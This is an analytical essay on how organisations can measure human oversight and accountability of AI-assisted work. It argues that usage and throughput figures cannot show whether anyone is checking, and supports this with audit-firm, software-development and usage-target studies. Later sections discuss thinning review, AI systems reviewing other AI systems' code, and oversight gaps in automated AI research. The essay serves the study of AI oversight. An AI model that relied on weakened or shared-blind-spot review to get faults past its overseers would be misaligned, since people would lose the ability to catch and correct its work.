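# Measuring accountability and oversight of AI-assisted work in organisations

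## What oversight and accountability mean, and what would count as evidence of them

Organisations that use AI systems need to know whether people still check the resulting work well enough to catch its faults (human oversight), and whether someone still answers for it when it goes wrong (accountability). They usually measure how many staff use the tools and how much work comes out, rather than oversight or accountability.

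AI-assisted work is work that an AI system partly produced or carried out and that a person or organisation answers for. A solicitor who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a tenant, then edits and signs it, is doing AI-assisted work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools or in other systems, with limited human direction between steps. For example, an accounts department might use an agent to open supplier invoices, match them against purchase orders and schedule the payments. The solicitor can correct a wrong sum in the draft before she sends it, but if the agent misreads a sum on an invoice, it schedules a payment for the wrong amount. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "action amplification" for this process, in which a small mistake in reading or reasoning leads to a change in the world that may be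 hard to reverse.

### Human oversight

Human oversight is people's ability, in practice, to notice faults in AI-assisted work and to correct or stop it. Laws such as the EU's AI Act now demand it for high-risk systems, but a legal demand doesn't settle whether a given reviewer is providing it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if they know this, can carry the action out and want to. That gives four conditions, all of which an effective reviewer has to meet:

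- Causal power. The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default.
- Epistemic access. The reviewer knows enough about the case, the risk and the possible remedies to see when to act and how.
- Self-control. The reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. This takes attention as well as freedom, so a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on fails the condition.
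- Fitting intentions. The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting aim crowds that out.

An AI system at a hypothetical insurance company reads each claim and drafts a decision with a one-paragraph summary. A human reviewer has a reject button and thirty seconds per claim, but cannot open the claim form, the photographs or the policy.

The button gives her causal power, provided that a rejected claim goes to someone who reviews it afresh. If the claim goes back to the same system and returns with the same decision, she has only a pseudo-option. She lacks epistemic access because she can't see the documents being summarised. She can spot a missing date or a self-contradictory summary, but a fluent summary looks much the same to her whether it is right or wrong. Her self-control is also doubtful, since at thirty seconds each she would review 960 claims in an eight-hour day, and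 few people would read the nine-hundredth as carefully as the first. Good intentions would make little difference to these problems.

More time alone wouldn't help her, because she would still have only the summary and not the evidence. Giving her the documents without more time wouldn't help either if the policy runs to forty pages. For other tasks, thirty seconds may be enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) compares confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows a driving offence, which needs more time.

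Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold for effectiveness open. They argue that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that "effective" means effective enough for the context. This is philosophically reasonable but makes measurement difficult, since two honest auditors could disagree about whether thirty seconds was enough for the same review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and test software, partly avoids this problem by pairing similar conditions with indicators. It measures time by the median length of a review compared with the time available, information by an audit of decision records for missing fields, and competence by the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches without assistance.

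The conditions also help to diagnose real failures. The EDPS describes three public schemes that used fairly simple algorithms and had a human check on paper. In Poland, job centres used a profiling system between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers forbade overrides. In the UK in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised school grades with an algorithm, and its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, should most concern anyone who manages by output. The other conditions were formally in place, and staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice. But performance targets undermined the fourth condition by rewarding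 the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still miss faults, particularly through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with less checking than it needs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. But harm may be rare because the AI system is good and the reviewer adds nothing, so a low incident count supports a claim about oversight only alongside an estimate of what would have happened without the reviewer. An organisation therefore needs evidence both that its reviewers were in a position to catch faults and that they caught them.

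### Accountability

Accountability is a relation in which an identified person or body, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum entitled to question and judge it. The actor can also face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal. This definition follows Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who narrowed the term in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) after complaining that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

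Account-giving usually has three stages: informing, debating and judging. For example, a loan officer tells her bank's credit committee what she decided and why. The committee asks why she relied on an AI system's estimate of the borrower's income, then accepts her answer or cuts the amount she may lend. A public dashboard of every lending decision would not replace this process, because openness doesn't by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. Without that possibility, he sees only a non-committal supply of information.

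*LAAF* (2026) applies the relation to applications built on large language models and lists five elements, all of which must be present: the actor, the forum, the standards for judging conduct, the process of explanation, and the implications that follow. The standards are easy to overlook in AI-assisted work, but a reviewer can explain why she approved a claim only if there is some agreed idea of what approval required.

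For now, the actor has to be a person or an organisation rather than the AI system itself. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies much the same test, finds that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it, and looks for ways to change this.

Accountability is easy to confuse with causal responsibility, which concerns what brought an outcome about. If an AI invoice agent misreads a digit and causes a wrong payment, the head of accounts may have to explain the error even if they did nothing to cause it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places accountability after the event and, following the political scientist Johan Olsen, counts assigning causality among its tasks.

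Legal liability means that the law can require a person or organisation to pay compensation or face a penalty. Bovens treats courts as one kind of forum among several. A firm can settle a claim for damages without explaining anything to anyone, and a disciplinary tribunal can call a doctor to account without a court. Sterz and colleagues hold that a reviewer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the risk in question, but they warn against extending that conclusion to law.

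An organisation can have oversight without accountability. Suppose twelve analysts at a bank check AI-drafted credit reports against the borrowers' accounts. They have the time, the documents and the authority to send a report back, and they catch nearly every fault. But they share a single login, so when a bad report slips through and the credit committee asks who passed it and why, nobody has to reply. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A regulator could still hold the bank as a whole to account, but that would not identify anyone who can explain the report.

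Accountability can also exist without oversight. Suppose an insurer's head of claims reports to the board each quarter on an agent that has settled 40,000 small claims, and she will lose her job if it goes badly, but nobody checks any settlement before the insurer pays it. Her position resembles that of a minister who answers to parliament for decisions made by civil servants far below. Being accountable may give her a strong reason to introduce checks, but it can also lead to blame for people who had no power over the outcome.

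Some accounts of human control combine oversight and accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that has two requirements. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and "tracing" means that its behaviour leads back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Both of the invented firms would probably fail on tracing, which seems right. But a single test doesn't show that the bank needs a record of names while the insurer needs somebody to look at the settlements.

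More accountability does not always improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But they also point out that a reviewer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation would satisfy anyone, may let a bad output stand.

### From use to an answer

Several steps link the use of an AI tool to accountability for the result: people produce work with the tool, someone checks the work, the checks catch errors, the corrections prevent harm, and an identified person or body answers for the decisions. Invented figures for an insurer illustrate how one step can happen without the next.

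| Link | Measure | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Claims handlers who use the AI tool each week | 40% | 90% |
| Output | Claims decided in the month | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Checking | Claims that a reviewer opened | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors caught | Faulty decisions that reviewers corrected | 60 | 60 |
| Harm avoided | Faulty decisions that still reached claimants | 140 | 340 |
| Answering | Disputed decisions that a named person could explain | no record | no record |

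The figures assume that 2% of decisions are faulty in both months, that reviewers pick claims at random, and that they catch 60% of the faulty ones they open. The measures of use and output look good. Reviewers are as busy as before and correct as many mistakes, but they now open a quarter of the claims instead of half, and the number of faulty decisions issued uncorrected has more than doubled. The insurer would not normally know that number, because nobody has found those faults yet.

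The AI tool may make fewer mistakes than the staff did. If reviewing stayed the same, the fault rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.8% to keep the number of faulty decisions reaching claimants at 140. Reviewers would then correct about 25 decisions a month rather than 60. But a manager would see the same drop if the fault rate had stayed at 2% and the reviewers had stopped paying attention, and 375 faulty decisions would then reach claimants.

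The count of corrections is a proxy measure, which is a quantity people measure in place of the one they care about, usually because it is easier to count. A proxy is sound as long as the two quantities rise and fall together, and showing that they do takes separate evidence. For example, Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, either the model is performing well or the review is a formality, and readers cannot tell which from the approval figure alone.

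So a measure taken at one link supports a claim about another only with further evidence. To show that checking catches errors, an organisation needs cases whose right answer it already knows, such as faults planted in the queue, or an independent recheck of a sample. To show that catching errors prevented harm, it needs to know how serious the errors were and whether the correction came before the payment or refusal took effect. Severity has to be assessed separately because a misspelt name and a wrongly refused claim each count as one fault in the table. Giving an account requires a forum that can ask for one and a record to base it on. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that whoever may have to give an account may need to decide beforehand what information to keep.

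Recent proposals for evaluating AI agents move in this direction. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, rather than note that an approval step exists. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the success rate of human review as something either to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Stating the assumption is easier than measuring the rate, and better than leaving it unstated. The insurer, for example, would write down "we assume that reviewers catch six in ten", so that others could at least question the basis for the figure.

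For the later links to hold as the volume of AI-assisted work grows, the number of harmful faults that get through must not grow, and someone must still be able to explain the decisions to a forum entitled to ask. The share of items that reviewers open can fall harmlessly if the work gets more accurate or if reviewers concentrate on the risky cases.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves, defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight it gets. The paper distinguishes both from oversight capacity, because an organisation can have able reviewers and still skip the review to save money. Automation could plausibly narrow the gap by freeing people's time for checking, by leaving fuller logs than human work does, or by making fewer errors.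 It could also plausibly widen the gap by producing more to review per hour, by making errors harder to notice, or by costing staff the hands-on knowledge that lets them recognise a fault. Only data can settle which effects are stronger in a given organisation, and the most informative data may be the hardest to get. Chan and colleagues rate retrospectives, which study known defects and the review each one had received, as the most laborious of the measures they recommend to companies for tracking oversight.

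*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes figures that AI developers have already reported. Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity and on its ability to oversee and intervene in what its research agents do. OpenAI has reported on productivity, the use of coding agents and how often tasks needed human intervention. Neither company has proposed a threshold for any of these measures at which it would limit the work.

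## What usage and throughput measures show and do not show

Usage measures show how much people use AI, counted in active users, sessions, licences or tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes). Throughput measures count the work completed in a period, such as claims decided or code changes merged. Many organisations also report the share of work produced with AI and the hours it saves.

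Suppose that in October the reviewers at the insurer with 20,000 claims a month start approving every claim that reaches them without opening it. The AI tool and the number of incoming claims stay the same.

| Measure | What it counts | Question it answers | Reading once checking has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | Staff who used the tool in the period | How widely have staff taken it up? | Still 90% |
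| Tokens | Text that the model read and wrote | How heavily do staff use it, and at what cost? | Unchanged |
| Share of work produced with AI | Items with some AI contribution, divided by all items | How much of the work depends on AI? | Unchanged |
| Items completed | Claims decided in the month | How much work comes out? | Unchanged, or higher if claims had been waiting for review |
| Hours saved | Usual staff time per item minus current time, times the number of items | How much staff time does AI free? | Higher |

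If an organisation stopped reviewing AI-assisted work, its measured hours saved would rise because review takes time. Dropping 5,000 monthly reviews of six minutes each would free 500 hours a month, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly count those hours as saved by the AI tool. Staff estimates of time saved may also be unreliable. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them.

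### Why good figures don't show that anyone is checking

The case against using these measures as evidence of oversight has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure is evidence that oversight works only if it would read differently when oversight fails.
2. Usage and throughput can stay the same, or improve, when people stop checking.
3. So usage and throughput are not evidence that oversight works.

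Premise 1 follows from ordinary probability. How strongly a measurement supports a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that measurement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the insurer's board thinks there is a 50% chance that reviewers are checking properly. If 90% adoption has a probability of 0.8 whether or not they are, the ratio is 1, and the board's estimate should stay at 50%. Now suppose an independent recheck finds that reviewers caught most of the faults in a sample. If that result has a probability of 0.8 when reviewers check properly and 0.2 when they don't, the ratio is 4, and the board's estimate should rise to 80%.

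A throughput figure can provide strong evidence about checking when combined with another figure. If a single reviewer approved 3,000 forty-page policies in an eight-hour day, she had under ten seconds for each and cannot have read them. The combined figure is informative because it would have been different if she had read the policies. Such figures are much better evidence against oversight than for it. A believable number of approvals per day rules out only the most extreme failures, so it should raise confidence only slightly.

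Premise 2 is too weak, because almost any measure can look good when checking has failed, including a recheck that happens to draw an easy sample. The argument works only with the stronger claim that usage and throughput are about as likely to look good whether or not anyone is checking. This is usually plausible for usage, since the software logs a session whether or not anybody reads the output. An exception is a firm whose reviewers use the AI tool to check work, where usage would fall if they stopped checking.

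A sudden rise in throughput might be slight evidence of weaker oversight, because skipping a slow review normally speeds work up. But uncaught faults come back as complaints and corrections, which take up staff time and may eventually slow the work down, sometimes months later. Faults can also raise measured throughput. An insurer that counts every reopened claim as a new item will record two completed items for one botched decision.

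With premise 2 strengthened in this way, the conclusion holds for usage and throughput figures taken on their own. The conclusion doesn't imply that oversight is poor wherever usage is high.

### What the largest UK audit firms monitored

Audit firms check other organisations' figures for a living, so they might be expected to measure more than usage. In April 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, asked the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approve and monitor automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) covers technology that auditors use to assess risks or gather evidence, from routine data analytics to machine learning that searches all of a company's journal entries for unusual ones. It largely excludes generative AI because the firms were then using it for chatbots and similar aids.

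All six firms tested tools before release to check that they worked as intended and gave reliable outputs, although some had no formal policy for this. After release, the firms generally monitored only some of the more widely used tools, mainly to find out how many audit teams were using them, typically for licensing purposes. One firm reported usage against targets for certain key tools. None formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality, though the subject sometimes came up in other work, such as investigations into the causes of problems.

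So the firms had evidence that the tools could work and that teams were using them, but no systematic evidence that the resulting audits were better. A tool can flag the right journal entry and a hurried auditor can still dismiss it. The FRC did not find that the tools had made audits worse. It relied on the firms' own answers, discussions with them, their documents and a small sample of tools, and it presents the results as a snapshot of the second quarter of 2024.

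Defending the firm's approach, Emily Jefferis, head of audit quality at KPMG UK, told the Financial Times that quantifying the effect of such tools was a "subjective matter" (report reproduced in caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality*, 2025). She said the firm carefully monitored adoption with a range of indicators and was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI to use on every engagement.

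She is right that this is difficult. An audit that finds nothing wrong may be excellent or careless, and teams may choose a tool for the audits that suit it, which would bias any simple comparison between audits with and without the tool. But subjective judgements can still be measured. Two experienced auditors could independently examine a sample of the transactions that a tool flagged and the audit team dismissed. KPMG could then report how often they thought the team was wrong and how often they disagreed with each other. It could not learn either of these things from the fact that a tool had reached every auditor on every engagement.

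Usage figures are easy to mistake for measures of quality. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* said one unnamed firm had indicators of the tools' contribution to audit quality, but the FRC describes that firm as reporting usage against targets.

The firms may well have improved since. They told the FRC they were looking to develop this kind of monitoring, and by June 2025 the regulator said they had begun to modernise their oversight, although the Financial Times report gives no example of a new quality measure. The FRC, which published guidance on documenting AI tools at the same time, encouraged the firms to set policies or metrics for consistently evaluating the tools' effect on quality. It argued, in part, that a firm that knows which tools improve its audits can spend its money on those and spot the ones that don't.

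### More code, and somewhat more software

Throughput seems closer than usage to what an organisation wants, but measured throughput depends heavily on which unit of output the organisation counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when AI use was less common, and compared how their output changed.

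Software goes through several stages before release. Developers write lines of code in files and record related changes together as a commit. They then open a pull request, asking others to review the changes before they are merged into the project. Each project has its own repository, and a version packaged for users is a release. Demirer and colleagues estimated how three kinds of AI tool affected each stage. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request. The figures below are for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the last column adds the effects together.

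| Unit | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined level (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 |

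A company with these developers could truthfully report seventeen times as much code, nearly three times as many commits, or 30% more releases. Lines of code are probably the worst of these measures, because AI agents tend to write wordier code.

These estimates come from observation, so developers might have adopted the tools just as a busy period began. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to tools without AI. Commits did not rise lastingly after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, and rose about 23% after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Both results are far below the 109% rise for interactive agents. The release figure is less certain than the commit figure. Few developers publish releases, so the sample is smaller, and the average rise of 20% combines a 29% rise among users of Anthropic's Claude Code with almost no change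 among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's interactive agents.

Released software may still find few users. Monthly releases of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% over 2025. The apps may be weak, or they may be good but unnoticed, and the data don't show which. Ratings and downloads are the study's only evidence on quality, and they are indirect.

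Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at the later stages, including review. In their model, AI output is useful only once a person has reviewed it, so the useful amount is either what the AI produces or what people have time to review, whichever is smaller. If an agent writes 100 changes and reviewers have ten hours to review them at a rate of four an hour, only 40 changes are useful. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for the weight of the previous stage's output and 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily that output can replace human effort. With these values, unlimited output at one stage would multiply the next stage's output by at most 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, if human effort there stayed the same.

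But the study assumes that review happens and doesn't measure it. In a real firm, reviewers could spend half as long on each change and pass eight an hour, so that 80 changes go through instead of 40. Throughput would be the same if the AI had started writing clearer code that took half as long to review.

### When usage becomes a target

*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A manager may learn something about how staff work from a count of AI queries, until staff start sending queries to raise the count.

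The best evidence of this comes from a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that many employees' monthly counts clustered at this minimum, and that 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company later changed its incentives and cut the target to 100, at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Other work-related queries changed little, and monthly sales among the sales staff rose by 7%.

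First-time use rose significantly after the medical-device company introduced its original target. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson whom Roytburg interviewed, was worried by Amazon's usage ranking but argued that most people won't change how they work without some incentive. The medical-device company's results fit both views, since a target can get people to try a tool and a high one can then fill the usage figures with noise.

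Rankings have had similar effects at technology companies, although the evidence there is mostly journalism. Amazon employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an internal ranking called KiroRank, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon shut the ranking down on 29 May 2026, the Miami Herald reported, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon said, according to Mediaweek, that a group of employees had created KiroRank to raise awareness and had never meant it to encourage use for its own sake. But one employee said they had inflated their figures after being told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told staff that their token counts would not affect reviews, Roytburg reports, but several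 still worried that managers were watching.

An employee at Meta ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many AI tokens they used, and the recorded total exceeded 60 trillion in 30 days. The ranking is gone, but Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has defended heavy spending on tokens. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on them and had become five to ten times more productive. That may be true of that engineer, but another person's token count doesn't measure their work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks accounts of the reaction at companies like Meta are overstated, and blames poor incentives that it did not find at other organisations.

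Some employers have made AI use part of staff appraisal. Accenture began collecting weekly log-ins for some senior employees in February 2026 and told them that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption", according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It* reported that Google began factoring AI use into some software engineers' reviews this year. Meta says it judges the impact of the tools, not how much people use them, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026). Judging impact is better in principle, but if a manager measures impact by volume of output, employees still gain nothing by checking that output.

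The Business Times' *Performance appraisals* reports on a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, 87% of whom said they had changed how they evaluate staff. Of those, 75% now reward how often someone uses AI, and 63% give more weight to critical thinking. Half of the leaders were also spending more time reviewing and guiding their teams' work. The survey's sponsor, monday.com, sells workplace software, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. An appraisal that rewards frequent use encourages staff to produce more AI-assisted work without encouraging them to check it.

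### What the counts are good for

Usage is still worth measuring, because an organisation can't supervise AI-assisted work if it doesn't know where that work is. Breaking usage down by team and task is an easy way to find out. If the insurer learns that AI drafts 5% of its motor decisions and 80% of its injury decisions, it can assign its most experienced reviewers to the injury decisions.

Such counts usually miss some AI use. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed or authored more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues think this figure almost certainly undercounts AI-assisted coding, partly because developers often commit AI-written code under their own names. When they checked their public measure of autonomous agents against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, they found that the measure had captured only 24% of the agents' users. An internal log should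 be more complete, but only for the tools it covers.

Counts also supply denominators. The insurer's 60 corrections a month mean little without knowing that reviewers opened 5,000 of 20,000 claims, a review coverage of 25%. The denominator has to be in the same units as the checking, which rules out tokens, because one claim might use 2,000 of them and another 200,000. Usage targets can also make denominators less reliable. At the medical-device company, nearly a third of the queries under the higher target were not distinct pieces of work that anyone needed to check. An organisation that wants to rely on these counts therefore has a good reason not to reward staff for raising them.

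Usage records can also reveal tools that nobody approved and tools that nobody uses any more. The FRC found that the audit firms generally did not monitor whether teams were using only authorised, current tools, and relied instead on preventive measures such as blocking downloads and removing old software remotely. Joshua Brown, head of information security at the cybersecurity company Spektrum Labs, told IT Brew that employees turn to unapproved tools when security makes the approved ones too hard to use. An approved tool's log can't directly record the use of unapproved ones. But if a team's output has doubled and it has hardly opened the approved tool, a manager should ask how the team is doing the work.

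It is also worth asking why a licence goes unused. Staff may have lacked training, had no need for the tool, or stopped using it because it kept making mistakes. If they stopped because of mistakes, they know about faults that other teams may still be passing on in their work.

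## What happens to checking when output grows

When AI tools increase output, someone has to find time to check the extra work. Review load is how much work each reviewer is expected to check in a given period. Review coverage is the share of items checked by a human other than the author. Review depth is how thoroughly a reviewer examines an item. Depth is the hardest of the three to measure, and organisations usually have to infer it from minutes spent, documents opened or comments written.

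Simple arithmetic connects them:

number of items × coverage × minutes per reviewed item = reviewer minutes used

If the number of items doubles and reviewers have no more time, coverage multiplied by minutes per item has to halve. Otherwise, unchecked work piles up. The invented insurer's reviewers spend 500 hours a month on 5,000 claims, at six minutes each. Reviewing all 20,000 claims this way would take 2,000 hours. With the same staff, the insurer has three options:

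- It can keep reviewing a quarter of the claims.
- It can review every claim for a minute and a half.
- It can insist on six minutes for every claim and let 15,000 more join the queue each month. After a year 180,000 claims would be waiting, which is three years' work.

The insurer can only escape this choice by finding more reviewer time, producing less, or making claims quicker to check.

Queues become a problem before reviewers run out of time, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook model, which has one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. If reviews take six minutes on average, work waits an average of 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 114 minutes when she is busy 95% of the time.

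People complain to managers about long review queues, but not about claims that a reviewer approved in ten seconds. This creates pressure to shorten the queue by checking fewer claims or checking each one less thoroughly.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how a company copes with growing output. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one unnamed software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

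To estimate AI's effect on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among the developer's colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose to 1.5 times its earlier level and the colleagues' to 1.1 times, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase to about 1.36 times (1.5 ÷ 1.1). This design is called difference-in-differences, and it is "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times.

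Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use multiplied output by 1.46, and general growth across the company accounted for the rest of the increase. They are more confident in the direction of the effect than its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and some other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

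The study's design covers output but not the company-wide changes in review. The study has only one company and no comparison group, so the review figures describe what happened but do not show how much of the change AI caused.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%.

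Falling coverage and rising volume compound each other, increasing the number of unchecked changes. The table applies the old rates to 1,000 changes and the new rates to 2,000 and 3,100 changes, the last of which matches the company's actual growth.

| | 1,000 changes, old rates | 2,000 changes, new rates | 3,100 changes, new rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 390 | 420 | 650 |
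| Human approval without a comment | 500 | 940 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 640 | 990 |

If output only doubled, the number of changes that no other person had looked at would rise from 110 to 640. At the company's actual growth, that number would rise about ninefold.

On these figures, the reviewers handled more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of reviews with comments grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with each person having time for only a few careful reviews and handling the rest more quickly.

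A reviewer may read a simple change closely and find nothing to say, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that the review was careless. About half of all pull requests received such approvals even before the mandate, but these approvals now make up a much larger share of the human review that remains.

Waiting times at this company also rose as review coverage and depth fell. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of changes were merged, counted from the first recorded work on each change. For changes with written human comments, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell, but only because a smaller share of changes received careful human review.

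### Whether the code got worse

Several of the study's findings suggest that the code did not suddenly get worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were busier than usual, but they were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

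AI-written changes also received more attention than other changes. After the mandate, they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Both comparisons are between changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size.

A comparison within one month can't detect a decline that affects every change in that month, so this result is compatible with the finding that review got thinner. Reviewers could have halved their comments on everything and still commented slightly more on the AI-written changes. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that reviewers approve AI-written code without scrutiny because an AI wrote it. The extra 20% is weaker evidence of care, since it measures elapsed time, and a change can sit untouched for most of a day.

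He and colleagues argue that the flat merge rate is weak evidence about quality because merging depends on review, and review had changed. If AI made the code worse while reviewers became more lenient, the worse code would lower the merge rate, the leniency would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out. A flat merge rate is therefore about as likely when checking has weakened as when nothing has changed.

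Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging, so a lenient reviewer can't directly hide them. But somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and some faults take months to appear. The share of reverts can also fall because developers are adding so many other changes. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, and they conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality. That conclusion seems right, but it leaves open whether the code is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

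AI-written code might also need less checking than people expect. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from AI agents with 2,275 from humans in popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

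However, project maintainers had already accepted these changes. Across the larger dataset, they rejected 2,135 of the agents' 9,428 pull requests, or about 23%. Developers also mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks. The result therefore supports trusting agents with such tasks when someone can still reject their work, but it gives much weaker support for removing that person.

### Could automated review be enough?

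At the company that He and colleagues studied, 68% of pull requests ended up with some human review and 84% with some automated review. So at most 16% had neither, and between 16% and 32% had only automated review. If the automated reviewers are good, the fall in human coverage may not have mattered much.

There is a reasonable case for automated reviewers. They don't get tired, and they can check every change. They could also catch more faults than human reviewers do. If people catch 60 of every 100 faults and an automated reviewer catches 70, replacing the people would let fewer faults through.

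But the automated reviewer's catch rate of 70 in 100 has to hold for the faults that actually occur. If the AI system that reviews the code is similar to the one that wrote it, the two may share misunderstandings, and the reviewer could do well on a test built from human mistakes but badly on the other AI system's mistakes. Overlap between the faults that human and automated reviewers miss also limits how many they catch together. They catch 88 of 100 if they miss faults independently, but only 70 if the automated reviewer catches everything the human would have caught plus ten more. An organisation can measure this overlap by planting known faults and recording which reviewer catches each one. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

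Human review has traditionally also taught developers how code written by others works, as Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that AI review can't replace human understanding of AI systems unless it is proven adequate, and they want independent auditors to question developers about their work.

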